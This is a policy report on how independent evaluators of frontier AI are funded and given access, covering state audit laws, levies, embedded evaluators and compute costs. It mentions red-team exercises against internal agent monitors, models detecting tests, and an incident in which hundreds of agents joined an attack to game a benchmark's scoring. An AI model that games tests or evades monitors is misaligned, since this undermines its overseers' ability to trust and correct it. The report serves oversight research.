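Some legislators worried that anyone could set up as an auditor. CNHI, a newspaper group, quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, as saying that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job. Amendments then tightened the rules on who may audit, and Curran became a sponsor of the bill two weeks after his remark. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, still objected that Illinois would make private firms decide "highly subjective" questions about safety. The objection is fair, even though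 TechNet represents companies with an interest in avoiding audits. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but frontier safety has few of those, which leaves auditors more room to please their clients.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audits as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety work to requiring them to show that it operates as intended. Cooley compares the audits with those of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, where the platforms also hire and pay their own auditors.

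California chose to regulate the auditors. AB 1405 requires the state to open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors pay an annual fee. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry, which fills part of the gap in the Illinois law. AB 1405 does not itself require companies to buy audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described an early version as setting minimum standards for audits under other state laws. The official summary of the final law gives the state no role in assigning auditors, so the company selects one from the registry.

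Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job only during the audit. An auditor could therefore join the client right after finishing, provided that nobody had discussed the job beforehand. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill together with SB 813, which, CIO Dive reports, establishes how private verification organisations can check AI systems against state law.

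*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) makes clear that the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its controls are "operating as intended", but as in Illinois, the company decides what those controls are intended to do.

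The company also selects the auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards themselves. One provision helps by sending the auditors' reports to an independent committee of the board, so bad news does not have to pass through the managers whose work the auditors checked. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain if accreditation became compulsory, but her question is a good one because the accord leaves the answer to each company.

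### Taking the choice away from the payer

A levy is the most direct alternative. Developers still pay, but they pay into a common pool and have no say in who gets the money. It could work like this:

1. A law sets the rate and defines which developers owe it.
2. A regulator or tax office collects the money and keeps it in a separate fund.
3. A board without members from the developers decides which models and dangers most need testing.
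4. The board appoints evaluators and pays them a fee that it has fixed in advance, whatever they find.
5. A second team repeats a sample of the tests, and the board stops using evaluators whose results do not hold up.

The fixed fee and the repeated tests come from the Gujarat experiment.

Two American states have laws that impose small levies on AI developers. From 2027, Illinois will charge each large frontier developer a share of the cost of running its new law. New York's law does the same for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The page is a weak source because it copies a Wikipedia article. Both charges pay for officials rather than evaluators, but a legislature that wanted a pool for evaluation could extend an existing charge.

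Assignment can also work without a pool if the developer pays for its own audit and an outside body picks the auditor. That body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, remove those with ties to the developer, and draw lots or choose the best match for the model. The developer would pay a standard fee and could object only on narrow grounds, such as an evaluator's work for a rival. California's registry could supply the list from 2029.

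Random assignment requires a long list of qualified evaluators. If only four firms can test a model for biological risks and three of them have worked for its developer, excluding those three for conflicts of interest leaves one firm to draw. While evaluators are this scarce, a board that appoints them for their expertise and publishes its reasons is probably more realistic than a lottery. But a board is easier to lobby, so random assignment should replace it as the list grows.

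An endowment removes the need to keep asking for money. A donor or government gives a large sum once, trustees invest it, and the evaluator spends the returns. If the trustees spend 4% a year, matching the UK institute's £60 million would take £1.5 billion. Few donors could give that much, and a government that did would tie up money its successors might want for something else. A cheaper option is a five- or ten-year grant that the donor cannot cancel over a finding.

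The equivalent of a levy between states is a system of assessed contributions, in which each member of an international body owes a share of the body's budget under an agreed scale. The UN's scale depends mainly on national income. The United States pays the maximum share, 22%, and China pays about 20%. On that scale, an international testing body with a budget of $135 million would cost China about $27 million a year and the United States about $30 million, nearly three times what it now gives CAISI.

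In September 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and Western countries, proposed a broader approach. The statement they signed in Venice called for Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, supported by states, philanthropists, companies and experts, which should grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. The money would pay for independent safety research and for methods that let a state check a developer's evaluation results without learning the developer's secrets. With several funds and different backers, an evaluator would not have to depend on one payer. But the signatories did not settle who would choose the recipients or what would oblige anyone to contribute. Those rules would have to come from a levy or an assessed contribution.

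### What a small levy would raise

A levy of 0.1% of revenue on the two largest independent AI companies would raise about $135 million a year, roughly $70 million from OpenAI and $65 million from Anthropic. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

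Both revenue figures come from unnamed sources, so the result is only as reliable as those sources. The figures are also run rates, which project a company's recent revenue over a full year. A levy on the previous calendar year's revenue would raise less, because both companies have been growing quickly.

Even so, the sum is large compared with current budgets. It is about 1.7 times what Britain gives its institute and 12 times CAISI's current budget, and it would still be almost five times CAISI's budget if Congress granted the full $28 million. It would pay for roughly 500 of the Challenge Fund's largest grants every year. If both companies' true revenue were a third lower than reported, the levy would raise $90 million, about as much as the British and American institutes' combined budgets.

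The levy's $135 million is much less than the Venice signatories had in mind. A levy ten times as high would bring in $1.35 billion, and even that is probably not a significant fraction of world spending on AI research.

Extending the levy to other developers would raise more money, but it would be harder to define what to charge. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, while Google and Meta use AI throughout businesses that earn most of their revenue from advertising. A levy on AI revenue would reward Google and Meta for classifying that revenue as something else. A levy on all revenue would be hard to avoid, but Google's payment would then depend largely on how much search advertising it sells. The computing power a company uses for training may be a better base, since it tracks the activity that creates the risk and Illinois already uses it to decide which models its law covers.

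### Capture and sudden withdrawal

Company-paid audits are the most exposed to capture, because the developer chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. Having someone else assign the auditor would remove both powers while the company still pays, so it would improve on the Illinois law at little cost. It would not address evaluators who hope for a job at the developer. The 12-month rule that California dropped would be a better remedy for that.

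Under a levy, developers will lobby the board instead of the evaluator. They will ask for seats and have a plausible case, because they pay the bill and know the systems best. A pool funded almost equally by two companies is especially vulnerable, since its managers will worry about upsetting either one. Making the payment a legal debt, as Illinois does, helps because a developer then owes the same amount however harsh the last report was. An industry pool such as the AI Safety Fund lacks this protection.

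A government that funds an evaluator can steer it without changing its results. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five areas of focus: the adoption of AI in the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. CAISI still tests models, and its priorities include security. But an institute with these priorities has less reason to look for dangers that would put customers off American products. An endowed body would be safer from this kind of redirection, but its founder would pick the first trustees, and it would have a conflict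 of interest if its endowment held shares in AI companies.

Sudden withdrawal of funding is a separate danger from steering. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* shows how far American figures can swing. For 2026, the president asked for about $833 million for NIST, and Congress gave it about $1.85 billion. For 2027, he has asked for about $800 million, a cut of roughly 55%, while proposing more for CAISI. The need for Congress to agree has protected NIST's funding so far, but it did not stop Lutnick from changing the old institute's mission under the president's direction. Britain's four-year plan makes it easier to hire people on long contracts, but a later government can revise it.

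How reliably a levy funds evaluation depends on its details. California will put its auditors' registration fees into a special fund, but officials can spend the money only when the legislature votes to release it, so the registry could be idle even when the fund is full. Illinois has a sturdier rule, which requires developers to also make up any shortfall from earlier years. A levy on revenue raises less in a slump, when developers may be cutting their own safety teams. A reserve built up in good years would cover the gap.

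A developer can withdraw too, by not buying the audit. In Illinois, it can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. OpenAI takes in $1 million every eight minutes at its reported run rate. The fines will probably matter less than the embarrassment of being sued by the Attorney General. A company that broke its promise under the White House Accord would face only embarrassment.

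### Free riding and the cost to small developers

A test result is useful to every country that can read it, so each government is tempted to let another pay for the test. Britain spends about seven times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI, although OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. Some of that difference comes from how governments label their budgets, since NIST has at least $45 million for other AI work. Most countries spend far less than Britain and can use whatever its institute publishes.

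Assessed contributions directly address the problem of funders steering evaluation, because every member owes a share. But states can pay late or not at all, and the two countries with the largest shares also have the most frontier developers. If either stopped paying because it disliked a finding, the body would lose a fifth of its budget. A lower maximum share would make the body harder to threaten but would shift the cost to countries that build no frontier models.

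A levy based on sales instead of headquarters location can avoid much of the problem. The Illinois charge already applies to any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, wherever the company is based. A group of countries could similarly charge developers based on their sales in each market. Developers would then gain little by moving, and a country with no AI companies of its own could still contribute in proportion to its use of AI. However, developers could face overlapping charges and audits. Illinois lets them comply through a federal law with equivalent requirements, including independent audits, but makes no such allowance for foreign laws.

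For small developers, the design of the charge matters more than the total. An audit has fixed costs, because the auditor has to understand the company's systems whatever its revenue. If an audit cost $1 million, a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million would pay 0.2% of its revenue, and OpenAI would pay less than 0.002%. A levy of 0.1% would cost the same small developer $500,000. The Illinois charge could be a fixed fee or could scale with revenue, because the law requires each large developer to pay a "pro rata share" without stating what the share is in proportion to. If the state simply divides the bill by the number of developers, the smallest will pay as much as OpenAI.

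Large developers may pass the cost on to smaller companies that build products on their models, but at 0.1% this would add only two cents to a $20 subscription. Revenue thresholds are a more serious problem, because a company with modest revenue can train a powerful model on investors' money, and the Illinois audit rule would not apply to it. Lowering the threshold would cover that company but could require an audit it can't afford. A pool avoids this problem because the board can send evaluators to a small developer and pay them with money from the large ones.

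## What access to AI systems do outside evaluators need, and how can they get it?

An evaluator with secure funding can still learn little if the developer limits its access. Anyone with an account can find out how a public product behaves, but to find out whether a company would notice one of its own models misbehaving, an evaluator needs records, tools and conversations with staff that customers don't get.

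In 2024, outside auditors of leading AI models mainly had black-box access, which let them only send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors also need white-box access to a model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results. It also called for auditors to disclose how much access they had. A clean result from an audit with only black-box access rules out much less than one from an audit with white-box access.

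### What each level of access can show

Black-box access lets evaluators see how a system responds to its users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself and carries fewer risks than stronger access. Auditors can also repeat a query as often as necessary. Some models can now recognise a test, which undermines the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A single dangerous answer proves that the system can give dangerous answers, but even a thousand refusals may only mean that the evaluator never found the right wording, or that a filter outside the model blocked the reply.

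Evaluators can measure what a model is able to do by testing it with its safeguards switched off. This matters because filters sometimes fail, and someone who steals the model's weights can run it without them. Evaluators who test the model both with and without its filters can also measure how much protection the filters provide. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

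Developers sometimes also give evaluators the model's raw chain of thought. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and also provided access to their most capable internal models. The chain of thought can reveal that a model reached a harmless answer for a worrying reason, although it does not always accurately reflect how the model reached that answer.

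Some refusals remain when the filters are off because the developer trained them into the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can often remove them cheaply. It therefore shows how much dangerous ability the refusals hide, and roughly what an attacker could get from stolen or downloaded weights. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. METR reviewed the method and recommended changes. The results of such tests need careful interpretation because fine-tuning may also give a model abilities it did not have before. Fine-tuning a weaker model on the same examples gives a useful comparison.

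Evaluators with white-box access can look inside a model for causes of its behaviour. For example, they can search its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) for signs that it has detected a test. They can also calculate which change to an input would most raise the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of guessing at prompts. This makes their attacks stronger, so a failed attack is better evidence of safety. These stronger attacks are probably the more dependable benefit for now, since researchers still struggle to interpret much of what they find inside a model.

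Even complete access to a model doesn't show evaluators how its developer uses and monitors it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the worst dangers may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo claims that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but METR's work supports the argument well.

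METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research using non-public material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the survey revealed little about overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR read a private version of the next report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and neither this criticism nor the earlier one could have come from testing a model.

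The same is true of weaknesses in a company's monitoring. In March 2026 a METR researcher reported on three weeks spent attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported on three weeks spent doing the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, since "independently audited" could describe any of this work. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. The highest level requires continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The scale measures how much confidence an audit can justify, which depends on time as well as access. A team that has the weights for two days might justify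 less confidence than one that has spent months with the company's records.

### Developers' objections

Copying a model's weights to an evaluator's computers gives thieves a second place to steal them from, and attackers do target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

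The usual solution is to keep the model's weights on the developer's hardware. An evaluator can work on that hardware in a secure room, or use a structured interface, which runs the evaluator's tests on the developer's computers and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal protections of this sort, and OpenAI's current protocols include a secure on-site environment. These arrangements greatly reduce the risk of theft, but the developer may be able to watch the evaluator work and learn which tests are coming. The evaluator also has to trust that the interface runs the model the developer says it does.

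Trade secrets are a harder problem because the same fact can be both valuable to a rival and essential to judging a risk. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

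Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster and so increase the danger. The argument is serious, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

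METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows. A second outside team with the same access could check METR's interpretation without revealing the confidential material.

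Publishing a dangerous finding in full may help the people it warns against. In staged publication, the evaluator tells the developer first, waits for a fix, and then publishes without the details an attacker would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside evaluators include time to fix problems before findings are published. Waiting makes sense when a flaw can be fixed, but it needs a deadline. There is much less reason to wait when the finding is that a company ignored its own safety rules, because an attacker can do little with that information.

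Testing can also delay a release, which costs the developer money and may let a rival launch first. Evaluators who get access only when a model is finished have to hold up the launch or rush their work. Letting them follow the model through training would reduce this delay, because they could do much of the testing earlier. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions before release since GPT-4, so developers can evidently provide such access.

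### Safe harbours and flaw reporting

Many useful evaluators are academics, journalists and hobbyists who test public products and will never get an invitation from the company. A test that provokes harmful output can look exactly like misuse, so the company may close the evaluator's account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers offer two protections to people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They would promise not to sue these people (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour is harder to run because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. The paper suggests that developers let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, or give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal. Outside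 vetting would also stop a company from approving only the researchers it likes.

A protected researcher still needs somewhere to send a finding. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes at developers that include a safe harbour, and a way to pass reports on to every company affected. These proposals draw on computer security, where companies have long run programmes for outsiders who report bugs. Sharing reports between companies matters more for AI than for much other software, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on others.

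A safe harbour gives researchers no more access than customers have. It also binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor, or another company whose systems the test reaches, can still act against the researcher. But it is inexpensive to offer, and it works for researchers in Nairobi as well as in San Francisco.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most developed protection for external evaluators so far. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against external evaluators who test their riskiest models and publish the results. The promise applies only if the evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business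 days, which provides the deadline that staged publication needs.

### What governments can request and what they can demand

The American and British institutes depend on developers' consent. CAISI relies on agreements with five American developers, and the two oldest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, cover major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either. Voluntary agreements can begin quickly and give extensive access, since a developer may show a trusted institute things it would fight to keep from a regulator, but the developer can also stop cooperating.

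Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on covered frontier models, sets up a separate voluntary route. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order focuses on hacking, and its classified process for choosing the covered models will measure their cyber abilities. Developers can attach conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and non-disclosure, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

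Independent scientists get little from the order. Tanner and colleagues note that it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and reduces NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to a consulting role. They find it unclear whether this access will support CAISI's evaluations or operate separately from them. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warns that classified thresholds would let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. It also asks whether officials could use the timing of a review to extract concessions, which would make the scheme less voluntary than it appears.

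The EU has the strongest legal power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. It can also evaluate one to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

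Article 92 gives its power to the Commission, so outside scientists get access under it only if the Commission appoints them. The code of practice covers more of the routine work. Its signatories agree to bring in qualified external evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip this step if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce. The developer also chooses the evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign when it appeared in 2025.

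These routes would work better together. An institute with a voluntary agreement can study a model early and closely, and a developer has more reason to keep such an agreement if a regulator could otherwise compel access. The United States has voluntary agreements but no regulator that can compel access, though most of the leading developers are American.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what access a developer may offer when it isn't required to offer any. The break-in happened in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then brought in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

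METR had published a guide to such investigations on July 28. It set out the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's approach involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, which is a lot to do in six days.

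METR reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents had joined the attack. If the three investigators had divided up the messages and files and spent six eight-hour days only reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They wrote that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Greenblatt added on X that these agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

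The investigators could at least say all this publicly. They described the weaknesses of their method in their report, and METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate in September. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to models and the tokens to run them.

Even this short visit added to the public account. Tom's Guide describes the agents as trying to cheat on a benchmark. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about working out how the test was scored, and less about stealing the answers. This finding is tentative because of how the investigators reached it. A developer trying to prevent a repeat would want to know which account is right, because locking up the answers would not remove the motive to work out the scoring.

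### What became of the embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies compared this access to an employee's, so outsiders have a fairly clear standard for judging what the companies did next.

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

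Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, combines similar publication rights with employee-like access. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices.

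OpenAI followed on November 16 with the agreements described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ a good deal from one another:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, with six staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | First-tier access; needs approval to publish |
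| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, with six staff for four months | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | A single run; the scope of a second evaluation is not agreed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
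| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to fulfilling the pledge. It leaves out model architecture, which could matter because some white-box work depends on knowing how a model is built. Outsiders cannot yet tell how the terms will work in a dispute. McCandlish says METR's heavily redacted November report came from a separate project that began well before the pledge, so it was not a test of the new arrangement.

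Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, was a less reassuring choice. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they examine.

OpenAI's agreements give outside evaluators much less access than an employee has. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

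The rules on talking to staff are probably the worst part. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report that HeadTopics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. That would deter many people with something awkward to report. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

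OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI recently dismissed him and two other researchers, all closely involved in METR's Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason had to do with sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to help an evaluator.

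The agreements do have one strong protection. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states in advance the conditions under which its staff will work. This openness does not give evaluators more access, but it makes it harder to present a restricted evaluation as a complete one.

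### When a government restricts a model

All the embedded evaluations described so far take place at American companies, so an evaluator in another country needs the American government's tolerance as well as the developer's consent. On July 1, 2026, Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the summit guide by Tanner and colleagues, published a Brookings commentary on what he called the Trump administration's "embargo on Anthropic's latest models". He wrote in the title that the embargo "scorches" the administration's "hopes to export American AI".

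Kerry's concern there is trade, but an embargo would also end foreign evaluators' black-box access, along with that of ordinary customers, unless it exempted them. A British or Kenyan team that had found a flaw in one version could no longer check whether the next version fixed it, and another foreign team could not repeat the original test. The first team would still have its old results, but the developer may have changed the model since.

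Export controls make deeper access even more fragile. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but another government could introduce a similar one. A foreign institute might then need a licence for white-box work, even in a secure room in San Francisco.

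Executive Order 14409 adds a less obvious barrier. According to Taft, developers and the US government will together choose "trusted partners" for early access to covered models. A foreign safety institute could be chosen but has no right to be. Because the thresholds are classified, the institute might also never learn why the United States considers a model dangerous.

An embargo could weaken the EU's position as well. The AI Act gives the Commission authority over models on the European market, so a model that never enters that market is largely outside its authority. The model could still harm Europeans, since an agent running on a computer in California can attack a computer in Paris.

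Governments can reasonably limit who uses a model abroad if it could help someone carry out a serious attack, and every extra evaluator is another possible leak. But a handful of vetted testers pose much less risk than a general release, so a restriction could exempt them by name. It could also let a foreign institute send its tests to a domestic team that runs them and returns the results. The institute would have to trust that team, but it would still choose the tests.

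Foreign evaluators' access is more secure when they can download a model's weights, because a government can stop the next release but cannot remove the copies they already have. For closed models, the exemption has to be in place before the restriction takes effect, because an evaluator who loses access halfway through a test may have nothing to publish.

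## What computing power, staff and tests do evaluators need, and who lacks them?

Evaluators who have access to a developer's model also need computers to run tests on, people who can build and interpret the tests, and tests that are still hard enough for the model. Few countries have enough of any of these.

### Computing power

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of linked computers that can work on one job). China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. The Panel's count leaves out smaller clusters and any that their owners keep secret, although The Indian Express presented the figures as shares of all the AI computing power in the world. The figures also show where the clusters are, not who may use them. Academics can't use a private company's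 data centre just because it is in their country.

The shortage matters much less for evaluation than for training. A $200 million training run costs as much as nearly 10,000 runs of the expensive mathematics benchmark described below. An evaluator of a closed model doesn't need a cluster, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the evaluator pays by the token (a word or part of a word).

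Evaluation is getting more expensive, though, because tests now include long tasks for agents. A multiple-choice benchmark needs only one short answer per question, but an agent may spend days writing code, running it and rereading its own work, and the evaluator pays for all the computing. The Panel adds that realistic environments for testing agents cost more to build than knowledge quizzes, and that few organisations have invested enough to create them.

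### What one benchmark costs

Evaluators rarely publish detailed costs, but Epoch AI did for a set of 68 mathematical conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires a model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. The model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The computing for one model should therefore cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300), and for the five models in Epoch's first round at most $102,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

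Astra's run went over the spending limit because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices. Epoch metered the run at an older model's prices, but Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Each failed attempt had actually cost $545 to $572, which puts the whole run at about $37,000. Epoch corrected the score by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405. An outsider who tests a model before release may therefore not know what the test will cost.

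Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the agent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five problems. Astra solved two of the three additional problems in only one attempt out of three. Most of the effort produced no solutions, including 172 attempts at 56 other problems.

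It matters little whether a model can solve two mathematics problems or five. But if the tasks were stages of a cyberattack, an evaluator who could afford only one cheap attempt at each would have missed three stages the model can complete, and a patient attacker might find them. A poorly funded evaluator is therefore likely to underestimate danger, and may report in good faith that a model is safer than it is.

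Spending $220,000 would use more than four-fifths of the largest grant from Britain's Challenge Fund, leaving a university team about $46,000 for salaries. A small institute that ran ten benchmarks of this size on five models, with a single capped attempt at each task, would spend about $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget, before paying any staff. It would also have to repeat much of the work whenever a developer released a new model. METR avoids such bills by accepting free tokens from developers, but developers could withhold the tokens too.

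### Public computing schemes

Several governments offer researchers free or cheap computing. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers based in the United States submit proposals, and those selected get computing time for free. At the launch, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. The full $1 million, shared among all applicants, would pay for 49 capped runs of Epoch's benchmark.

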